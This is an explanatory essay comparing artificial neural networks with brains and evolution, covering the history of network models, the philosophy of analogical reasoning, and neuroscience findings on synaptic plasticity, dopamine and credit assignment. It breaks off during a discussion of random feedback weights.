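# Neural networks compared with brains and with evolution: what the analogies support and where they fail

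## What is being compared, and when does an analogy count as evidence?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, the program works through many examples while a procedure adjusts the weights to improve the output. Chatbots, image generators and the programs that beat people at chess and Go run on such networks.

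The unit in a neural network began as a simplified description of the nerve cell, and people have reasoned from brains to networks ever since to argue about what networks can learn and what they will never be able to do. More recently, they have also reasoned from evolution. Natural selection and network training both produce capable systems that nobody designed part by part, and some writers on AI have used this similarity to draw conclusions about what goals trained networks will have and whether machines will cooperate. Judging these arguments requires a fair description of the things being compared and a rule for when a similarity counts as evidence.

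### Neurons and units

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body, branching fibres (dendrites) that bring signals in, and a long fibre (the axon) that takes signals out. It connects to other neurons at junctions called synapses. Signals at some synapses push the cell towards firing, and signals at others hold it back. When the push passes a threshold, the cell sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its axon. A neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so a stronger stimulus generally produces more spikes rather than bigger ones. Synapses can also become lastingly stronger or weaker. Most neuroscientists regard this process, called synaptic plasticity, as a main basis of learning.

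An artificial unit is a simplified version of this. It multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and applies a fixed curve, called the nonlinearity, to the total. A common curve is output = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), where e is about 2.718. Suppose a unit receives the signals 1 and 0.5 over connections with weights 2 and −1. The total is 1.5 and the output is about 0.82. A very large total gives an output near 1 and a very negative total gives an output near 0, so the curve works as a softened threshold. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

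An artificial unit omits much of what a biological neuron does. It outputs a single number, while a neuron produces a train of spikes over time. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of what AI has taken from neuroscience, lists further differences. A biological neuron typically either excites the cells it contacts or inhibits them (Dale's principle), whereas an artificial unit can have a positive weight to one neighbour and a negative weight to the next. Inhibitory neurons come in hundreds of subtypes that target different parts of other cells. Dendrites also produce their own spikes, so some computing happens before signals reach the cell body.

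It is hard to tell from such a list which differences matter. Etter cites experiments in which networks that obeyed Dale's principle trained as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that inhibition kept the excitatory signals centred and on a standard scale. Ordinary networks do differ from brains in this respect, but the difference seems to have almost no effect on performance on those tasks.

### How the borrowing went

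The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts took the first step in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They started from the observation that a neuron at any moment either fires or does not, so its firing can stand for a statement that is true or false. A neuron that needs two active inputs to fire computes "A and B". If it needs only one, it computes "A or B", and if the second input is then made inhibitory, it computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such neurons without loops can realize a very wide class of logical expressions. They also designed a small net that reproduces a sensory illusion, in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels briefly hot. The net's "heat" neuron fires when the heat receptor fires, or when the cold receptor fires and then falls silent.

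The nets that McCulloch and Pitts described had fixed connections and so could not learn. McCulloch and Pitts knew that brains do learn, but argued that one can replace any net whose connections change with an imaginary net of unchanging neurons that behaves the same way. Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, so they did not take this equivalence as an account of what happens in the head. They wrote in their introduction that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

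The perceptron introduced learning. Rosenblatt (1958) presented it in *The Perceptron* as a "hypothetical nervous system" and hoped to use it to predict learning curves from facts about neurons. He also had a machine built that identified images. Engineers came to treat the perceptron as a device for identifying images, but Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that it was "first and foremost a brain model".

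In perceptrons, a person fixed the connections into the units between input and output by hand, and only the connections after those units learned. The network therefore could not discover new features for itself. This limit is hard to remove because of credit assignment, the problem of deciding which connections to change, and in which direction, to improve performance when thousands of weights may have contributed to a wrong output.

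In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) gave the answer that the field still uses, though they noted that others had found variants of it independently. They measured the network's mistakes with a single number, the error, which grows as the actual outputs move further from the desired ones. Each weight has a slope, which is how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and moves weights with steeper slopes further. Backpropagation calculates these slopes by working backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error.

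Two demonstrations in the paper show the benefit of this. In one, a network had to determine whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any information about symmetry, so a network that only adds up evidence from each input must fail. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, the network had learned a solution with two intermediate units, whose weights were equal and opposite on the two sides of the row. In the other, Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, of the form "Colin has an aunt, who?". It got the remaining four right. One intermediate unit had learned to separate the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family, though none of this was explicit in the input, which had a separate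 unit for each person.

The same paper ends by calling the procedure, in its current form, "not a plausible model of learning in brains". In the networks of 1986, the unit came from neuroscience and the training method came from calculus. Later designs also borrowed from neuroscience (Etter traces layered image-recognition networks to the visual system), but arguments from "neural" networks to brains need to account for the fact that the name describes the origin of one part, the unit.

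### Training a language model

A language model is a large network that takes in text and produces more of it. In pre-training, the first of two main training stages, the model learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns probabilities to what comes next, and gradient descent adjusts the weights according to how much probability the true continuation received. This is close to supervised learning, in which a system trains on inputs paired with correct answers, such as photographs with the label "cat". Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that people need not supply those answers, because a trivial operation on the raw data sometimes yields them. For text, the correct answer is the next word in the passage.

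A model that has only been pre-trained will continue a question as readily as answer it. The later training stages, together called post-training, shape it into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the model on examples of the behavior they want. They also score answers the model produces itself and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Both stages change the weights. A finished model can also adapt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a user defines four invented words, the model can then use them in a sentence because the definitions are in its current input. This adaptation is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone stores the text and supplies it again.

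### Natural selection

Natural selection is a change in a population that happens when three conditions hold. Individuals differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents in the respects that differ (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others because of those differences (differential reproduction). For example, a population of beetles might be 1 per cent brown and 99 per cent green. If colour breeds true and brown beetles leave 10 per cent more surviving offspring because birds find them harder to spot, slightly more than half of the population will be brown after fifty generations. If all the beetles were green, there would be nothing to select. If colour did not pass to offspring, the brown beetles' extra offspring would not make the next generation browner, and if both colours bred equally well, their shares would change only by chance.

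At every step, gradient descent works out which change to each weight would be an improvement, whereas evolution has no way to work this out in advance. Gradient descent also usually works on a single network rather than a population of competing copies. Whether these differences matter depends on what someone wants to infer from the analogy.

### Three comparisons

People who liken AI to living things may be making any of three comparisons, which are easy to confuse. The first compares a network with a brain at a given point, looking at how their parts connect and what their activity represents. The second compares training with learning over a lifetime, matching changes in the network's weights to changes in synapses. The third compares training with evolution, matching the training run to the history of a whole lineage, although writers disagree about what each stage of training corresponds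 to.

Evidence for one comparison does not automatically support another. A network could represent pictures much as the visual cortex does, but have learned to do so by a procedure that no brain uses. The same fact can also look different depending on the comparison. Rothschild, who thinks AI can teach us something about human learning, concedes that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters. This looks grossly inefficient compared with a child's learning, but less so compared with evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to shape the nervous system that the child starts with.

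### A test for analogies

An argument from analogy uses a source, which we know fairly well, to draw a conclusion about a target, which we want to know about. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the usual form: the source and the target are alike in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature too, or something like it. Thomas Reid used this kind of argument in 1785 to suggest that there might be life on other planets, since like the Earth they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

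In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. The fact that a network runs on silicon and a brain on living cells therefore doesn't by itself count against an analogy between them.

Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences is not a sound way to weigh an analogy. Bartha shows why with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is the same length as", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to think that line segments of equal length do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

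The strength of an analogy depends on how the properties are connected within the source. The logician George Joyce argued in 1936, in a passage that John Norton discusses in *The Material Theory of Induction*, that the inference is worth something only if the known similarity and the inferred property are causally connected. Mary Hesse, whose work of the 1960s shaped the modern discussion, made a similar demand and added that an argument is weak if something peculiar to the target tends to prevent the property in question. Bartha's account also allows connections that aren't causal, such as mathematical proof, but keeps both requirements. The source must show a clear connection between the known similarities and the inferred property, and there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

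In arguments about what machines will do, where the properties at issue have causes, an analogy supports an inference only if the feature that caused the property in the source is also present in the target. Easwaran's review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* gives an example that meets this condition. Beta-blockers affect the heart rate of animals by blocking the receptors for adrenaline. Adrenaline affects the human heart in the same way, so it is reasonable to expect the drugs to work in people, even if people differ greatly from laboratory animals in other respects.

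### Birds and aeroplanes

A bird's wing, tilted slightly upward, pushes air down as it moves forward, and the air pushes the wing up. The wing's shape, tilt and speed produce this lift. Feathers and bone matter only for keeping the wing light and in shape. An aeroplane's wing also moves forward through air at a tilt, so what we learn about lift from a gliding bird also applies to the aeroplane. For example, if either wing tilts too steeply, the air stops following its upper surface and much of the lift is lost.

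Flapping does not carry over from birds to aeroplanes. A bird in level flight needs thrust, a forward push to offset drag. Its muscles can only pull its limbs back and forth, so it gets thrust by flapping. An aeroplane has an engine that turns a propeller or drives a jet, so the cause of flapping is absent. Anyone who had argued from birds that flying machines must flap would have been wrong, however many other similarities they listed.

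However, the aeroplane still needs thrust and gets it another way. When a mechanism is missing, the analogy no longer supports the conclusion that depended on it, but the conclusion may still be true because a different cause may produce the same result. Pietsch raises this point in *A causal approach to analogy* against his own version of the causal rule, under which an inference holds exactly when the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to the prediction.

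### Objections to the test

The causal rule may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one, yet Bartha considers the argument persuasive. Nappo (2021), in *Close encounters with scientific analogies of the third kind*, goes further and argues that non-causal analogies form a distinct class that the standard classifications miss. Pietsch's reply, in effect, is that a correlation can support a prediction if it has a common cause, even an unidentified one, but an accidental correlation cannot. Franklin's case fits this account well, because lightning is an electrical discharge.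 Franklin also wrote "Let the experiment be made", recognising that his list still had to be tested.

Norton objects that a causal connection is not enough. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, and the connection between wave and medium is causal. Nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light, being a wave, must also have a medium, which they called the ether. The idea lost support after Einstein introduced relativity. Physicists could not have found the error by examining the form of the argument, and only further facts about light settled the matter. This is a good reason to emphasize the second half of the rule, the presence of the cause in the target, and to be wary of arguments that start from a shared effect, since two things can both recognize faces or write fluent English by different means.

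Philosophers also disagree about how strongly even a sound analogy can support a conclusion. According to Easwaran, Bartha thinks an analogy can make a conclusion plausible enough to investigate but can hardly do more. Pietsch holds that predictive analogies, such as drug trials in mice, can do more than this and give reliable evidence about people where the relevant causes match. The two views are closer than they look, because Pietsch's view requires us to know a good deal about the causes before we draw the inference.

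Much of that knowledge is missing for brains. Etter writes that the precise rule governing synaptic change is still unknown, and Rothschild writes that we lack a well-developed theory of the mechanisms behind human learning. Rothschild therefore compares people and machines by the kind of learning problem they solve and the general form of the procedure, and leaves aside whether the brain contains anything like a particular network. A comparison at that level is easier to defend but supports fewer predictions, because a broad description such as "gradual learning from error" fits many mechanisms that would behave differently in a new situation.

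## What is known about how brains learn?

Biologists know a good deal about how a single synapse changes, but much less about how changes at many synapses add up to a skill or a memory. They discovered the main rules of synaptic change over about seventy years, and the later rules mostly covered cases that the earlier ones could not explain.

### Cells that fire together

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed, without direct evidence, that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. For example, if a neuron that responds to the smell of food often fires just before a neuron that triggers salivation, the first would become better at setting off the second over time.

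In 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported evidence that synapses can strengthen. They stimulated a bundle of fibres in anaesthetised rabbits that runs into the hippocampus, a region that mammals need to form new memories of events and places. After a few bursts of rapid stimulation, a single test pulse down the same fibres produced a larger response than before, and the increase lasted for hours. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation. Synapses can also undergo a lasting weakening, called long-term depression.

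Many of these synapses have NMDA receptors, which are channels in the membrane of the receiving cell. The sender's chemical signal opens the channel, but a magnesium ion blocks it until the receiving cell's voltage rises, so calcium flows in only when both cells are active at about the same time. As Etter describes, a high level of calcium switches on enzymes that add receptors of another type to the synapse, so the next signal has a larger effect. The whole process uses information available at the synapse and, unlike gradient descent, does not depend on whether the change improves performance.

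### A window of milliseconds

Bliss and Lømo stimulated many fibres at once, which gave only a coarse picture of timing. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo recorded from pairs of connected rat neurons in a dish and made the two cells fire a fixed interval apart, sixty times in a row. The synapse strengthened if the sending cell fired within about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakened if it fired within about 20 milliseconds after. This effect, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens synapses whose input came early enough that it could have helped cause the receiving cell to fire.

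A mouse that turns left and finds food three seconds later needs to connect two events much further apart than this narrow timing window. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, conclude that such tight timing might not account for the plasticity that behaviour induces. Etter adds that the standard protocols need many pairings, while animals sometimes learn from one experience, and that calcium levels in brain slices differ from those in living brains. Most of the evidence for stable synaptic change comes from slices, and *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* treats it as a great unsolved question whether lasting changes also occur amid the variable activity of a living brain.

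### Learning a place in one lap

Some of the best evidence from living animals concerns place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. A silent cell in hippocampal area CA1 can gain a place field in a single trial, through a process called behavioural-timescale plasticity.

The trigger is a plateau potential, a surge of voltage in the dendrites that lasts much longer than a spike. According to *Synaptic memory and CaMKII*, a plateau strengthens inputs that arrive along with it or several hundred milliseconds earlier, but has no effect on synapses by itself. In other experiments, the gap extends to seconds. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* notes that the process does not require repetition or simultaneous activity in the two cells, which were both part of Hebb's proposal.

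*Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* describes this in mice running laps. Silent cells went about 23 laps on average before abruptly acquiring a field within one lap. The new field began before the place where the plateau had occurred, by a distance that depended on how fast the mouse was running. A rule that works over seconds should have this effect. If it reaches two seconds back, the field will start 20 centimetres early in a mouse running at 10 centimetres per second, and 60 centimetres early in a mouse running three times as fast. On later laps the cell fires before the mouse arrives, so its activity predicts the place.

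These observations alone could not establish what caused the place fields. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual CA1 cells at chosen places in a virtual environment, and the cells then represented those places stably.

### A temporary trace and a third signal

A synapse can change in response to something that happens a second later only if it keeps a record of its activity. Neuroscientists call this record an eligibility trace. In Cone and Shouval's model, activity leaves one trace for strengthening and another for weakening. Both persist for seconds, and a plateau potential can convert them into a lasting change in the synapse's strength.

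In a three-factor rule, the first two factors are the activity of the sending cell and that of the receiving cell, which together leave the trace. The third is often a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine that reaches many synapses at once. In its simplest form the rule is:

change in strength = learning rate × trace × third signal

Suppose a synapse's trace starts at 1 and halves every second. A signal that arrives after one second produces half the full change, and one after three seconds produces an eighth. A synapse without a trace does not change even though the signal reaches it, so one broadcast signal can change some synapses and leave others unchanged.

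In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found such a time window in slices of the mouse striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. They activated single synapses together with spikes in the receiving cell, then released dopamine. Growth of the small bump that carries the synapse is a sign of strengthening, and the bump grew only if the dopamine came between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input.

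### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

A third signal is more useful for learning if it carries information about how well things went. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. The neurons fired when the juice was unexpected. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, they fired in response to the cue and hardly at all to the juice. When the expected juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped.

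Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague noticed that this pattern matched a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The quantity belongs to an algorithm called temporal difference learning. The program gives each situation a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. At every step it calculates a reward prediction error:

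error = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the current situation

The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then adds a fraction of the error to the value of the current situation.

In an example trial with three steps, a tone starts, a light replaces it, and juice worth 10 arrives. Here γ is 0.9, all values start at 0, and each update adds half of the error. Because the tone comes at random times, the waiting period before it keeps a value of about 0.

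| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Third | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| After long training | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 8.1 | 0 | −10 |

On the first trial only the juice produces an error, and half of that error gives the light a value of 5. On the second trial the light's arrival produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which gives the tone a value of 2.25, while the juice produces an error of 10 − 5 = 5. Over many trials the light's value approaches 10 and the tone's approaches 9. The only remaining error then comes at the tone, because nothing predicts it. The last two rows match what Schultz saw in the monkeys.

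This kind of match does not show how neurons compute the error. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the mechanism in mice. Instead of giving the mice natural rewards, they presented an odour and then directly stimulated dopamine fibres in part of the striatum. Dopamine activity gradually came to respond to the odour, to dip when the expected stimulation did not come, and to respond less to the stimulation itself. The dopamine had strengthened the responses of D1 neurons, one type of striatal neuron, to the odour.

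Campbell and colleagues then stimulated the D1 neurons of untrained mice in seven different patterns. Dopamine neurons responded with a burst when D1 activity rose and a dip when it fell, much as the formula predicts if D1 activity represents value. They estimated γ from these responses at about 0.53 per second, which means a reward two seconds away would count for about 28 per cent as much as an immediate one. This is good evidence that the circuit can compute a temporal difference, but weaker evidence about ordinary learning, because the stimulation was artificial and the learned responses were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water.

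The brain also seems to use more than one discount factor. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum reflect prediction errors over different time spans. Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that individual dopamine neurons in mice also discount the future at different rates. A set of estimates with different horizons contains information about when a reward will come, whereas a single estimate combines the reward's timing and size into one number.

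### Learning backwards from the reward

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, rather than carrying a reward prediction error. In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal that receives a reward looks back to see which cues came before it, and dopamine controls when this happens.

What the animal needs in the end is a forward prediction, the probability of a reward given a cue. The model obtains it with Bayes' rule:

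P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If a bell comes before nine out of ten meals, but bells are twice as common as meals, the probability that a meal follows a bell is 0.9 × 1/2, or 0.45.

The two accounts predict different rates of learning. The laboratory that developed ANCCR tested this in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) by giving thirsty mice a short tone followed by sugar water. One group received 50 pairings a day, about a minute apart, and the other received six a day, about ten minutes apart. The first group began to lick in response to the tone after an average of 94 pairings, and the second after 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, even though the second received about a tenth as many pairings in that time.

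The relation held for gaps between 30 seconds and ten minutes, but with gaps of an hour the mice needed 3.6 pairings rather than the predicted 1.3. Burke and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that had only six pairings a day, but a minute apart, learned as slowly as the first group, so the small number of daily pairings does not explain why mice with longer gaps needed fewer pairings. In another group, sugar water followed only half of the tones. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, close to the prediction of about 44 if the time between rewards sets the pace, and well below the prediction of about 91 if the time between tones does.

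ANCCR predicts this result because it updates its associations only when a reward arrives. It has to learn more from each reward when rewards are rare, so that the backward estimate and the background rates of cues and rewards cover the same period. In standard temporal difference models, the learning rate is a free parameter. Burke and colleagues improved the fit of such a model by raising its learning rate with the time between rewards, but it still took longer to learn at wide spacings, and they regard the adjustment as ad hoc.

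They also looked at when the dip for a missing reward first appears. In the model, it should appear before the response to the tone. In the table above, if the juice failed to come on the second trial, the error would be 0 − 5 = −5, although the tone does not yet produce a response. In the mice, the response to the tone emerged first, after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip emerged after about 107. Burke and colleagues allow that a modified model, in which animals learn the timing of a reward only after learning that the cue predicts it, might explain this.

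Other evidence supports prediction errors. Qian and colleagues trained mice to associate a cue with a reward, then added extra rewards, which weakened the animals' response to the cue. The response weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a second cue signaled them. The forward-looking prediction-error account easily explains this difference, because the mice would credit the signaled rewards to the second cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* responds in defense of ANCCR that the mice may have treated the two cues as partly the same, in which case every signaled reward still supported the original association.

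Another theory, proposed in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, explains both learning and dopamine by how much information a cue provides about when rewards will come. Burke and colleagues argue that theories of this type wrongly predict that animals learn no more from each reward when only half of the cues are followed by one than when every cue is.

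The effect of spacing now seems better supported than any explanation of it. It is evidence against temporal difference models with a fixed learning rate, but it doesn't rule out that dopamine neurons sometimes compute prediction errors, and Campbell and colleagues have found a circuit that appears able to compute them. The effect may also be limited to simple associations. Burke and colleagues suspect that repetition still matters for skills that require fine discrimination or precise movement.

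### Several rules in one neuron

In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) found two learning rules within single neurons, whereas most models of learning apply one rule to every synapse. They tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. The neurons were pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, which have one set of dendrites near the cell body (basal) and another that extends towards the surface of the brain (apical).

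Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell fired, as Hebb's proposal suggests. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active together with neighbouring synapses. When Wright and colleagues blocked the cell's spikes, strengthening diminished at basal synapses but not at apical ones.

In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama says the discovery fundamentally changes how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. That may be true, but both rules depend on activity near the synapse or in the same cell, and neither explains how a synapse could receive information about a mistake in behaviour.

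Dendrites may also do some of their own computing during learning. In *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026), Noguchi, Terada and colleagues imaged voltage in the dendrites and cell bodies of place cells while mice searched a virtual environment for water. According to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), the two generally matched in familiar surroundings. When the experimenters moved the water, the cell bodies adjusted quickly but some dendrites kept the old pattern. When they changed the whole environment, some dendrites took on a new pattern before the cell bodies did.

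The cause of this split is uncertain. In *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026), the neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau, who did not take part in the study, points out that neurons in this area connect densely to one another, so some of what looks like computation in a dendrite could come from the surrounding network. Mesa also describes unpublished simulations in which synapses near the cell body needed dozens of precisely timed pairings to strengthen, while distant ones could strengthen without a spike if enough of them were active together. This resembles the difference that Wright and colleagues observed, although the simulations modelled a different part of the brain from the one Noguchi and Terada imaged.

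Other recordings suggest that dendrites are less independent than this. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, measured voltage in the apical dendrites of pyramidal cells in the mouse cortex and found that it mostly rose and fell together across the branches. Brief local events occurred about three times a minute in awake mice, and none triggered a spike in the cell body. But these mice were anaesthetised or resting quietly, whereas Noguchi and Terada's were performing a task, and the cells came from a different region. Wong-Campos and colleagues also found that spikes travelling back from the cell body into the dendrites weaken with distance. Distant synapses therefore receive less information about when the cell fired, which might be one reason for them to follow a different rule.

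### The fruit fly's mushroom body

In one small circuit, the mushroom body of the insect brain, biologists have identified most of what is missing from these accounts. The mushroom body links smells to good or bad outcomes. In the fruit fly, each side of the brain has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which receives a seemingly random handful of smell inputs. Inhibition keeps most of them silent, so any one smell activates only perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of them, and the active cells serve as a label for that smell.

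The fibres of the Kenyon cells run through fifteen compartments, each with its own output neurons and dopamine neurons. Some output neurons make the fly more likely to approach a smell, and others make it more likely to avoid it. If a fly receives an electric shock while it smells banana, the shock activates dopamine neurons in compartments whose outputs favour approach. There the dopamine weakens the synapses of the active Kenyon cells, which are the ones that respond to banana. When the fly next smells banana, the signal to approach is weaker, so the fly moves away. Sugar activates other dopamine neurons, which weaken the outputs that favour avoidance.

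The evidence for this is causal, because the fly still learns to avoid the smell when experimenters replace the shock with artificial activation of the dopamine neurons. Toshihide Hige and colleagues showed in 2015 that pairing a smell with activation of these neurons weakens the synapses for that smell, even when the output neuron cannot fire. The rule therefore requires dopamine and activity in the sending cell, but no spikes from the receiving cell, so it is not Hebbian. Researchers have also mapped the wiring of the whole structure, synapse by synapse.

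Such a simple teaching signal is enough for this circuit because credit assignment is easy. The learning synapses are close to the behaviour they control, and each compartment has a fairly fixed effect on that behaviour, so the same dopamine signal can suit every active synapse in a compartment. The arrangement resembles Rosenblatt's perceptron, where only the later connections learned. The same kind of signal would not be enough for a network with many learning layers, where a change that helps at one synapse may do harm at another. Even in the fly, it remains unclear how the compartments' outputs combine into a decision and how short-term memories become lasting ones.

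The cerebellum, which helps vertebrates fine-tune their movements, comes closest to this among the circuits of the mammalian brain. Climbing fibres carry error signals to its main output cells, and the standard view is that these signals weaken synapses that were active at the time. Bouvier and colleagues have made a proposal that contradicts this view, but *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* concludes that the existing data on eye movements do not support the proposal.

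### What is unknown about the cortex

Nobody has established what learning in the mammalian cortex improves, whereas the programmer of an artificial network specifies the error that training should reduce. Etter suggests that a biological system's only objective may be survival, with more specific signals serving as proxies for it. Researchers have proposed that the cortex learns to predict its inputs or to obtain reward. It may do both, or do different things in different areas. Without knowing the objective, we can't measure how well a given synaptic change serves it.

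The plasticity rule is also unknown, despite the rules above. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* points out that most of them describe the average behaviour of an entire pathway, usually between excitatory cells. The findings of Wright and colleagues make the problem harder, because a rule measured at one group of synapses may not hold elsewhere on the same cell. The place-field rule comes from the hippocampus, and how widely the cortex uses something similar is an open question.

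Etter considers global signals such as dopamine unlikely to be the main driver of credit assignment, and says it is still unclear how cortical circuits compute local errors. One candidate mechanism involves two types of inhibitory neuron. The first normally damps activity in the dendrites. Signals about reward or attention can activate the second, which suppresses the first and so lets the dendrites respond strongly enough for their synapses to change. This could explain when a cortical neuron learns, but it doesn't by itself explain which neurons should become more active and which less. Recent recordings of neuron-specific signals in cortical dendrites bear on that question.

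Researchers do not know how the brain consolidates memories, or makes them durable, while it continues to learn. During rest and sleep, neurons repeat patterns of activity from earlier experience, which is called replay. Noguchi, Terada and colleagues found that dendrites that had been active together during navigation stayed coordinated during replay. Many neuroscientists think that replay strengthens memories, but Etter describes its exact role as unknown. Girardeau notes that researchers still disagree about whether the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay serve the same function in waking and sleeping animals.

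## Does the brain do anything like backpropagation?

Backpropagation calculates a separate adjustment for each weight, whereas a signal such as dopamine reaches many synapses at once. Francis Crick published a sceptical article on neural networks in 1989, and many scientists have since believed that the brain cannot deliver signals as detailed as backpropagation requires. Theorists have found ways round most of the objections, and recent recordings from mouse cortex show signals that differ from neuron to neuron. Researchers still disagree about whether those signals work like backpropagation.

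### A calculation with two weights

The smallest network that needs backpropagation is a chain of an input, one intermediate unit and an output, joined by two weights. To keep the arithmetic short, the units pass on whatever they receive unchanged. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 2. The intermediate unit's activity is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The target is 0, and the error is half the squared difference, ½ × (1 − 0)² = 0.5.

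The calculation then runs backwards:

- At the output, the slope of the error is the output minus the target, which is 1.
- A small increase in the second weight raises the output by half as much, because the intermediate unit's activity is 0.5. The gradient (slope) for the second weight is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- A small increase in the intermediate unit's activity raises the output by twice as much, because the second weight is 2. The slope for the unit is 1 × 2 = 2.
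- The first weight multiplies an input of 1, so its gradient is 2 × 1 = 2.

With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent lowers the first weight from 0.5 to 0.3 and the second from 2 to 1.95. The output falls to 0.585 and the error to about 0.17. In a deeper network, the program repeats the third step at every layer, multiplying by the weights that come after it.

### Why a brain could not do this directly

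The gradient for the first weight depends on the value of the second. A program can look that value up. In a brain, the second weight would be the strength of a synapse on another cell, and there is no obvious way for that value to reach the first synapse. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. The second weight affects the direction of learning as well as its speed. If the second weight were −2 and the target were −2, the output would be −1 and the slope at the output would still be 1, but the gradient for the first weight would be −2. The first weight should then go up instead of down, but a synapse that received only the output's error would get the same signal in both cases.

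Backpropagation also uses errors that can be positive or negative, since an output can be too high or too low. Such errors are hard for a single neuron to signal, because it cannot fire fewer than zero spikes and most neurons either excite or inhibit the cells they contact.

The backward values would also interfere with ordinary activity. In the chain, the intermediate unit has an activity of 0.5 on the way forward and a slope of 2 on the way back. If the slope replaced the activity, the gradient for the second weight would be 1 × 2 = 2 instead of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A program avoids this by finishing the forward pass before it starts the backward one. An animal's senses keep delivering new input, and nobody has found a mechanism that pauses the cortex's ordinary activity while it makes corrections.

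A final difficulty is that the brain would have to store the 1 and the 0.5 from the forward pass until the error is known, because the calculation uses them. Eligibility traces could supply only part of this information, since each one records only its own synapse's activity.

Beumer (2025), in *Credit Assignment in Cortex*, adds that the error signal may become too weak as it passes back through many layers. The softened threshold curve common in early networks has a slope of at most 0.25, so ten layers with weights of 1 would shrink an error to about a millionth of its size or less. Engineers reduced this problem by changing the curve and the architecture. In a brain, noise could swamp a signal that small.

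### Random feedback weights

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if errors travel back through fixed random weights. Suppose the backward weight in the chain is −1 instead of 2. The first weight receives a signal of −1, so it rises when it should fall, and the output at first gets worse, going from 1 to about 1.7. But the second weight still follows its true gradient and keeps falling. That gradient grows as the intermediate unit becomes more active. If the steps are small, the first weight ends at about 2.1 and the second at 0, and the output is correct.

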